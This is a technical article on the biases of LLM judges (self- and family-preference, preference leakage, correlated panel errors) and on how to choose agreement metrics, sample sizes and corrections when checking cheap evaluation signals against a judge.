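Whether a preference for detail is a bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that longer answers tended to win in one set of reference labels and lose in another. In the study, 21 judges chose the better answer in about 50,000 pairs and compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges with severe order bias). For one pair of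 home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, but all 19 found the same plan more specific.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how judges weigh the attributes. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights for them from reference labels, which came from people, other models or benchmarks. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The full method compares 87 attributes in both orders, which takes 174 judge calls per pair, while using only the six most important takes 12. For three of four judges, the six-attribute version worked better than putting the same attributes into the prompt as a rubric, and for the fourth it was about equal.

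Reweighting can't correct a wrong comparison. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

### Preference for its own outputs and its family's

Judges tend to favour answers written by the same model or by others in its family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong judge that usually prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right.

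*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did not reduce this bias, which was slightly lower, by about 8%, when the names were revealed.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, in which case it would accept another model's wrong answer too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating the experiments of four earlier studies. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model. They measured the judge's preference for its own answer as the probability that it chose that answer minus the probability that it chose the replacement.

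On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across all the experiments, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, but Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from other models in their own family. The Qwen judge gave answers from a smaller Qwen model 62.0% support, while judges from three other families gave the same answers 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families tested, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Yi's was also 7.6. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading because it mixes bias with answer quality. That method gave Qwen a bias of 16 points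 and Yi almost none, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. The judge assigned each token in an answer from its own family about twice the probability it assigned a token from another family. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect. The average difference of 6.7 points is large compared with typical leaderboard gaps. The median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points.

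These models were from 2024, but there is some evidence on newer ones. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own families, but Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b had no overall preference for its own summaries. A developer comparing models can avoid the most direct form of this bias by choosing a judge from a family that isn't in the comparison.

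Such a judge may still be connected to one of the models through that model's training data. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. If they then use the stronger model as the judge, it may favour the new model because the new model has learned its habits. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in 2025. The 3.4 to 8.4 points above measure preference within a model family, so they can't serve as an estimate of leakage. A developer can check for leakage by having an unrelated judge score the same answers and seeing whether the new model's advantage shrinks. This requires knowing where the training data came from, which model makers don't always disclose.

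### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge can also be wrong because it doesn't know the answer, and then removing the biases above won't help much. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with reference answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and had people grade all 1,200 answers. Judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct.

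The researchers also knew which questions each judge had itself answered correctly. These are GPT-4o's results for agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Questions | No reference answer | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

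The human-written reference recovered most of the lost agreement, while using GPT-4o's own wrong answer as the reference lowered agreement further. Human-written references also helped when GPT-4o graded single answers to questions it had got wrong, raising kappa from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81. A reference can also make up for a weaker judge. With human references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 in the paired test on questions it had got wrong, about twice GPT-4o's 0.30 without references.

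Each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check. Having people check answers written by a model takes less work. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa across the judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers and 0.69 with human-written ones. Skipping the check is risky, because references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong lowered kappa to 0.21. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

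Newer judges are more knowledgeable. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. But a judge's score on an existing benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will grade harder material. A developer can check whether the judge has the necessary knowledge by having it answer a sample of the questions and having an expert grade its answers.

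### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

If different judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

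For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. The mean correlation was 0.391. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of *k* is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean error correlation).

For this panel, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18, so the nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent measurements with equal variance divides that variance by *k*, but if every pair of measurements has the same positive correlation, averaging divides it only by *n*_eff. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise *n*_eff above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

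All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent errors. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others.

The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, did about as well as the panel, at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the nine judges' average accuracy was only about 67.5%, so a panel can still protect against choosing a poor judge.

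Judges from different companies still made correlated errors, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Having the judges write out their reasoning made their errors slightly more similar. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People's errors also overlap on ambiguous sentences, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones.

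Panels can reduce a bias that differs between their members. If each judge favours its own model family, a panel with one judge per family lets every family benefit from one judge's bias. A panel can't remove a preference that most of its members share, such as the preference for Markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

### Correcting the judge group by group

Most remedies so far address one bias at a time. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that uses human preference labels to correct many biases at once. It adjusts the judge's confidence after the verdict, without changing the model or the prompt.

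A judge's confidence can be accurate on average even if it is biased by answer length. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in the first answer on each of 200 pairs, and people prefer the first answer in 140 of them. People prefer it in 55 of the 100 pairs where it is longer and 85 of the 100 where it is shorter, so the judge's confidence is 15 points too high for longer answers and 15 points too low for shorter ones. Correcting for length would change the confidence to 55% and 85%, and the first answer would still win in both groups. But the same correction would reverse the verdict if the judge were 60% confident in a longer answer, because it would lower that confidence to 45%.

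Each pair belongs to many groups at once. For example, its first answer may be longer and also come from the judge's own model family. Correcting the confidence for one group can make the average wrong in another. Multicalibration, the technique behind CaLLM, aims to make the confidence right on average in every group and at every level of confidence. Classical versions repeatedly find a group with a remaining error and correct it.

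CaLLM searches for patterns in the judge's errors using the judge's confidence and the difference between the embeddings of the two answers, so the developer doesn't have to list the groups. The researchers tested it on five sets of human preferences and benchmark labels, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. It reduced group error by a median of 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for family, compared with 36%, 22% and 31% for the best of the other methods tested. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

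CaLLM worked best with plenty of labels. On the largest dataset, which has 73,900 pairs, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. On the much smaller RewardBench, two simpler methods left less order bias than CaLLM did. Telling CaLLM which groups to look for helped on RewardBench, and it reduced the remaining length error by about 32% on average across the five datasets.

CaLLM can miss a bias that leaves no pattern in the embeddings, and it has little data to learn from when a group is rare. It corrects bias on average, so the judge may still change its verdict on a particular pair when the order of the answers changes. CaLLM learns from human preferences, so a corrected judge will favour longer answers to the extent that the human labellers did.

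## Measures of agreement between a cheap signal and a judge

Even with a well-corrected judge, a developer can reach the wrong conclusion about a cheap signal by using a measure of agreement that doesn't match how the signal will be used. For example, a signal may mislabel many individual answers but still rank nine models almost correctly. Another may separate easy questions from hard ones but be useless for picking the best of four answers to the same question.

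| What the signal will do | What to compute against the judge |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail single items | Raw agreement, with Cohen's kappa or Youden's J |
| Score single items, with no cut-off yet | AUROC, or rank correlation if the judge also gives graded scores |
| Choose the best of several answers to a prompt | Top-1 accuracy and recovery |
| Rank models | Correlation of the models' average scores |

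All of these numbers take the judge's verdicts as correct, and errors in those verdicts are a separate problem.

### Labelling single items

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the signal and the judge give the same verdict. Like accuracy, it can be high for a signal that carries no information, even on graded scales. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three LLM judges rate chatbot replies from a public set with human ratings. The judges exactly matched the human rating 39.2% to 54.6% of the time, while predicting the same rating for every reply matched it 60.0% of the time.

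Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual pass rate. If the judge passes 95% of answers and the signal passes all of them, both are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. A signal that passes 90% of what the judge passes and fails 90% of what the judge fails has a J of 0.8. If the judge passes half the items, the signal's kappa is 0.80. If the judge passes 95% of them, kappa is only 0.43, although the signal is no worse at either kind of item. Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly for this reason. They also argue that correcting for chance makes sense for two raters of equal standing, but not when one of them is the truth. A developer can still use kappa to compare two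 signals on the same items, but not to compare results from sets with different pass rates.

Correlation ignores a constant offset. A signal that always scores two points below the judge correlates perfectly with it but never gives the same score. The offset doesn't matter for ranking, but it produces wrong labels if the developer applies the judge's threshold to the signal. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tests candidate judges against human scores first by correlation and then by kappa.

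### Overall and within-question agreement

A signal can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the easy question and one on the hard question. The signal scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. Its AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because all ten scores are the same.

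The ten right and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs. In 82 pairs the two answers belong to different questions, and the signal ranks 81 of these correctly. The other 18 pairs are ties, which count half, so the total is 81 + 9 = 90. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

overall AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, here 0.18. Many test sets have one answer per question, which makes λ zero. A high AUROC on such a set may reflect nothing but the difficulty of the questions.

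Bulut closely reconstructed one of several earlier probes trained to predict, from the first few tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a problem. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496, about chance, when comparing solutions to the same problem. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on problem difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873.

Other probes do carry some information about the particular answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a within-question AUROC of about 0.65 for its probe, but picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as picking the most common answer.

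Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty on five models, and every measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. This is not a problem for a developer deciding which questions to send to a stronger model. Years ago, translation researchers also had to choose which scores to compare when measuring agreement. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes three ways the field's main annual metrics contest has correlated scores: across all translations at once, among translations of the same sentence, and among translations by the same system.

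### Recovery

In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the signal picks the answer that the reference standard rates highest. Recovery measures how much of the possible gain in quality the signal achieves:

recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random).

Here "chosen", "random" and "best" are the average quality of the answers the signal picks, of a random pick, and of the best answers, respectively. Recovery is 0% for random selection and 100% for perfect selection.

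*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses a prompt whose four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an expected quality of 0.7425, so picking the best candidate gains 0.1575 over picking at random.

| What the signal does | Expected quality | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the 0.90 answer | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
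| Ties the 0.90 and 0.70 answers for first place | 0.80 | 50% | 37% |
| Ties all four | 0.7425 | 25% | 0% |
| Picks the 0.70 answer | 0.70 | 0% | −27% |

Picking the second-best answer here is worse than picking at random, because a random pick finds the 0.90 answer a quarter of the time. If the candidates scored 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.40, picking the second-best would also give a top-1 accuracy of zero, but its recovery would be 96%. Recovery is the better guide to what users gain, though top-1 accuracy is still useful when only one answer is acceptable.

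Correlation is a poor measure of how well a scorer selects answers. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scorers, nearly all of them reward models, on choosing the best of 32 answers in five benchmarks with checkable answers. The ranking of scorers by how much quality their choices lost had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their ranking by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a scorer puts in the right order, but only 0.64 with their ranking by ordinary correlation. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer's choices were worse than always taking the answer at one fixed position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight.

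### Landesberg's best-of-four study

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. Three answers came from Llama-3.3-70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used quality labels stored with the data as the reference standard, treating them as a proxy for true quality. GPT-5 would normally be the judge, but here it takes the place of the cheap signal. The same calculations apply when the cheap signal is a reward model or a probe.

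GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels over all answers, which many teams would accept. But recovery was only 21.0%, and top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for random picks.

To explain the gap, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Some prompts drew poor answers from every candidate, and GPT-5 scored those answers low. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between the deviations, was 0.27. Deviations made up only 26% and 19% of the two variances, so they contributed √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47, and differences between prompts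 contributed the rest.

Ties also made selection harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the labels. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. When the scores differed, GPT-5 favoured the better answer 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowers this to 55.2%.

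In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts but raised selection accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so ties were not the whole problem. Across five judges, rescaling the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

GPT-5 judged pairs much better when it compared the two answers directly than when it scored them separately. Landesberg tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, though both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison also detected differences that the separate scores had missed. Where the scores were tied but the labels were not, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9%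 of cases and was right in 78.5% of those.

The advantage did not carry over to full best-of-four selection, where the judge compares all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%, on only 40 prompts. These small tests are weak evidence about effect sizes, since 79.8% is far from the main study's 21.0%, but they give no reason to make the extra calls.

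Two more tests used GPT-5.2 as the reference standard for cheaper models, which is closer to the usual way of checking a cheap signal against a judge.

| Scorer | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |

GPT-4.1-nano had slightly higher correlations than GPT-5 did in the main study, but it recovered almost nothing. Even the within-prompt correlation is therefore not a safe substitute for measuring recovery.

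Agreement also depends on which candidates are compared. Adding a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the original four. A developer should test a signal on candidates as similar to one another as those it will score in use.

### Ranking models

To compare models, a developer averages each model's scores over many prompts. Unrelated errors on single items mostly cancel in the average, so a signal that agrees poorly with the judge on single items can still rank models much as the judge does. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings match. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

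*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) computed both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, with human votes as the reference standard.

| Judge | Kappa on single contests | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
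| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because each contest has only one person's vote, and because the judges could declare a tie while the researchers had removed tied votes. A kappa of 0.30 was enough for a nearly correct ranking, but Han and Kim found a median tau of 0.67 after predicting one above 0.8. Averaging can't remove an error that consistently favours some models. The two cheapest judges from Google and Anthropic came closest to the voters, which shows that they share the voters' preferences, not that their verdicts are more correct.

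A high correlation between rankings can also be easy to get. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) combined 256 human judgments with a rule that labeled every other document irrelevant. The rule's item-level agreement with people was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34), yet the resulting ranking of search engines correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more systems of widely differing quality raises the correlation even if a judge can't tell the best ones apart. The developer should therefore compute the correlation on the models that are in contention.

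*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cheap signal can correlate with judges' ratings of answers but barely distinguish the models that wrote them. The study had five small models answer 11,528 open-ended questions from Reddit and compared the answers with people's replies. One cheap signal, the cosine similarity between embeddings, had a rank correlation of up to 0.42 with the judges' ratings of how well an answer reflected the replies. It also gave real answers far higher scores than answers taken from other questions. But the five models' average scores all lay between 28.6% and 29.2%, and the largest difference between two models was less than 0.1 standard deviations.

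BERTScore precision, which measures how closely each token of an answer matches some token in a reply, seemed to do the reverse. It separated real answers from mismatched ones less clearly, but put the models up to 0.63 standard deviations apart. It ranked the models almost exactly from shortest to longest answers, and controlling for length reduced the largest difference to 0.09. MoverScore, a related metric, separated the models less, but its separation barely changed when length was controlled for (0.37 before and 0.34 after).

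The similarity score did not separate the models, possibly because they differed very little. Three LLM judges also found them nearly equal in how well they reflected the replies, with differences of at most 0.16 standard deviations. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings, so their data can't show whether the score missed real differences or none existed. Including a model known to be worse would show whether the score can detect a real difference.

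A developer may also want the signal to reduce the number of human labels needed to compare two models, rather than replace them all. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved then depends on the correlation, across inputs, between the difference in the two models' human scores and the difference in their signal scores. The share is roughly the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the human labels.

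### How many judged items a comparison needs

An agreement rate *p* measured on *n* independent items has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 80% agreement on 500 items, this is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If two signals agree with the judge on 80% and 82% of 500 items, each rate is well within the other's interval.

Testing both signals on the same items gives a sharper comparison, because items on which both match the judge, or neither does, drop out of the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of items as

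*N* = 7.85 × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the item-by-item difference. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Kotawala's example, the rates are 65% and 60% and the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.30, so the comparison needs 1,028 shared items. With separate samples, the same calculation gives about 1,470 items for each signal. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the requirement by a median factor of 2.15.

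For two cheap signals, σ² equals *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of items on which exactly one of them matches the judge. A pilot of a few hundred items is enough to estimate *d*.

| Difference to detect | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 | 23,540 |

These figures assume independent items, but four answers to the same prompt aren't independent. Resampling by prompt corrects for this. Each repetition draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, takes all the answers to each, and recomputes the difference between the two signals. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Groups larger than a prompt can matter too. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Kotawala could not reliably separate four of the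 nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. Allowing for the benchmark's 14 subjects raised that number to six.

Estimating recovery precisely takes many prompts because each prompt supplies only one choice. Landesberg's estimate of 21.0% had an interval from 18.9% to 23.3% with all 5,000 prompts, while an estimate from labels on a tenth of them had an interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. For rankings, the number of models also limits precision. With only nine models, Han and Kim could not tell from tau alone whether a judge's errors were random or systematic.

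More items don't help when a signal's average preference is wrong. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of models with a clear gap in the human votes and checked how many verdicts a judge needed to find the better model reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two signals are equally good. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a cheap commercial classifier, with three LLM judges on the same items from nine test sets, with an average of about 550 verdicts per set. They counted accuracy as equal only if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Of the 27 comparisons, 8 showed a significant difference, 8 counted as equal, and 11 were inconclusive.

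## How judge errors change the verdict on a cheap signal

Judging more items narrows the interval around a result, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If a learned signal's errors are unrelated to the judge's, the judge's mistakes lower the signal's measured AUROC by a predictable amount and don't change how signals rank. A signal that tends to err on the same items as the judge can outscore a better one.

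### Independent errors

In the 1,000-answer example, let *a* be the share of the judge's passes that are right (540/660 = 0.818) and *b* the share of its fails that are right (280/340 = 0.824). Suppose a learned signal has a true AUROC of 0.80. A developer who has only the judge's labels has to pair each passed answer with each failed one, which gives 660 × 340 = 224,400 pairs.

| Passed answer | Failed answer | Pairs | Chance that the signal ranks the passed answer higher |
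|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 151,200 | 0.80 |
| Good | Good | 32,400 | 0.50 |
| Bad | Bad | 33,600 | 0.50 |
| Bad | Good | 7,200 | 0.20 |

The middle rows have 0.50 because of independence. Among truly good answers, the signal's scores have the same distribution whether the judge passed or failed the answer, and the same is true among bad answers. In the last row, the judge is wrong about both answers, so a correct ranking by the signal counts as an error. On average, the signal's ranking matches the judge's in 120,960 + 16,200 + 16,800 + 1,440 = 155,400 pairs, which gives an observed AUROC of 0.69.

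In general, the four kinds of pair make up shares of *ab*, *a*(1 − *b*), (1 − *a*)*b* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Multiplying each share by its chance and collecting the terms gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. For training, it means that a classifier that maximises AUROC on labels with this kind of error also maximises the true AUROC. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) add in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that many standard training objectives, which only approximate the AUROC, lack this guarantee.

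Here *a* + *b* − 1 is 0.64. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.76, and a perfect signal as only 0.82. The factor is the same for every signal, so their order stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. A true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.2, and detecting it takes roughly 2.4 times as many items. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call the observed AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case. That is right in that no signal gains an advantage over another, but the observed AUROC is still too low.

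The factor also changes with the share of good answers. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were good and the judge kept its sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, it would pass 90 good answers and 270 bad ones. Only a quarter of the answers it passed would be good, *a* + *b* − 1 would fall to 0.23, and the signal's AUROC would appear to be 0.57 instead of its true 0.80. A developer might conclude that the signal fails on hard questions, even though only the labels have become worse. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J can also change with the share of positive items when the reference standard makes errors.

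### Two equally accurate classifiers

Suppose two cheap pass/fail classifiers both have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Each passes 480 of the 600 good answers and fails 320 of the 400 bad ones, so it is right on 800 answers and wrong on 200.

Classifier A's errors are independent of the judge's. It passes 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, whether the judge passed or failed them. Most of classifier B's errors are on answers that the judge also got wrong. It passes 80 bad answers, all among the 120 bad answers that the judge passed, and it fails 120 good answers, including all 60 that the judge failed.

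| True quality and judge's verdict | Answers | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, judge passes | 540 | 432 | 108 | 480 | 60 |
| Good, judge fails | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| Bad, judge passes | 120 | 24 | 96 | 80 | 40 |
| Bad, judge fails | 280 | 56 | 224 | 0 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 440 | 560 | 440 |

Classifier A agrees with the judge on 432 + 12 + 24 + 224 = 692 answers, or 69.2%. Classifier B agrees on 480 + 60 + 80 + 280 = 900, or 90%. As noted earlier, a perfect classifier would agree on only 820, or 82%.

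AUROC gives the same ranking. For a pass/fail classifier, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the true value is 0.80 for both A and B. Against the judge's labels, A scores 0.69 (as the formula predicts), the perfect classifier scores 0.82, and B scores 0.92.

B would still agree with the judge more often than A does even if B were much less accurate. Suppose B also failed 100 good answers that it and the judge had both passed. Its accuracy would drop to 70%, ten points below A's, but it would agree with the judge on 80% of the answers.

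A developer who has an estimate of the judge's accuracy can catch some of these cases. The judge is right on only 820 answers, so the judge and a classifier can both be right on at most 820. B agrees with the judge on 900, so both must be wrong on at least 80 of those (the true number is 140). Agreement above the judge's accuracy therefore proves that the two share errors, but lower agreement doesn't rule out shared errors. The worsened version of B agrees with the judge on only 80% of answers and still shares all 140 errors.

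High agreement with the judge is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. When a classifier and the judge disagree on a pass or fail, exactly one of them is right. B disagrees with the judge on 100 answers. B's accuracy would be 72% if the judge were right on all of them and 92% if B were. We can't tell from the judge's labels where in that range B's accuracy falls.

Even independent errors can reverse a ranking if the developer ranks classifiers by raw agreement with the judge. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 is 78% accurate, slightly worse than A. If its errors are independent of the judge's, it agrees with the judge on 70.8% of answers, slightly more than A. This happens because the judge passes bad answers more readily than it fails good ones, so its labels favour a lenient classifier. J still ranks the two correctly, at 0.39 for A and 0.32 for the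 lenient classifier, because independent errors multiply every classifier's J by the same factor, *a* + *b* − 1. Menon and colleagues prove that no measure that weights the two error rates unequally keeps a straight-line relation between its true value and its value against the judge for every classifier and every pattern of independent errors.

### What medical researchers found

Blood culture, the usual reference standard for typhoid, misses about half of infected patients but almost never gives a false positive. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) uses a constructed example to show how this affects the evaluation of a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. The example assumes that 20% of patients have typhoid and that culture finds exactly half of them, with no false positives.

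Among 1,000 patients, 200 are infected, and culture detects 100 of them. If the two tests err independently, the new test is positive for 80 of those 100, so its measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. Its measured specificity is too low, at 82.2%, because the 900 patients with a negative culture include 100 who are infected. The new test detects 80 of these, and they are wrongly counted as false positives.

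Next, Storey and colleagues gave the two tests' results a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients. The new test still detects 160 of the 200, but now 96 of them are among the 100 that culture finds. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 96%, although it still misses one infected patient in five. Culture also misses 36 of the 40 patients that the new test misses, so those 36 are left out of the sensitivity calculation.

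Two biases can also cancel. The researchers repeated the exercise with a reference standard that was 85% sensitive and 85% specific. When the two tests' errors were independent, the new test's measured sensitivity was only 51.0%, because many of the patients whom this reference called infected were healthy. It rose to 66.8% when the errors had a correlation of 0.4 among both infected and healthy patients, and to 78.6% at 0.7. The last figure is close to the true sensitivity, but the measured specificity in the same comparison was 98.3% instead of 90%.

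Developers more often need to know which of two signals is better than how good each one is. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference. In realistic settings, the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was usually only slightly biased. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Ratios of odds were less reliable and could be biased even when all errors were independent.

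Classifiers A and B illustrate the bad case, which arises in practice when a developer compares a probe trained on the judge's labels with an uncertainty score computed without them. Comparing two probes trained on the same labels is safer because both benefit from the judge's mistakes, though not necessarily by the same amount. Menten and Lesaffre also simulated studies that tended to use a different reference standard for each test. An analysis that ignored this overestimated the difference between the tests. Comparing published results for two signals could lead to the same error if each paper used a different judge.

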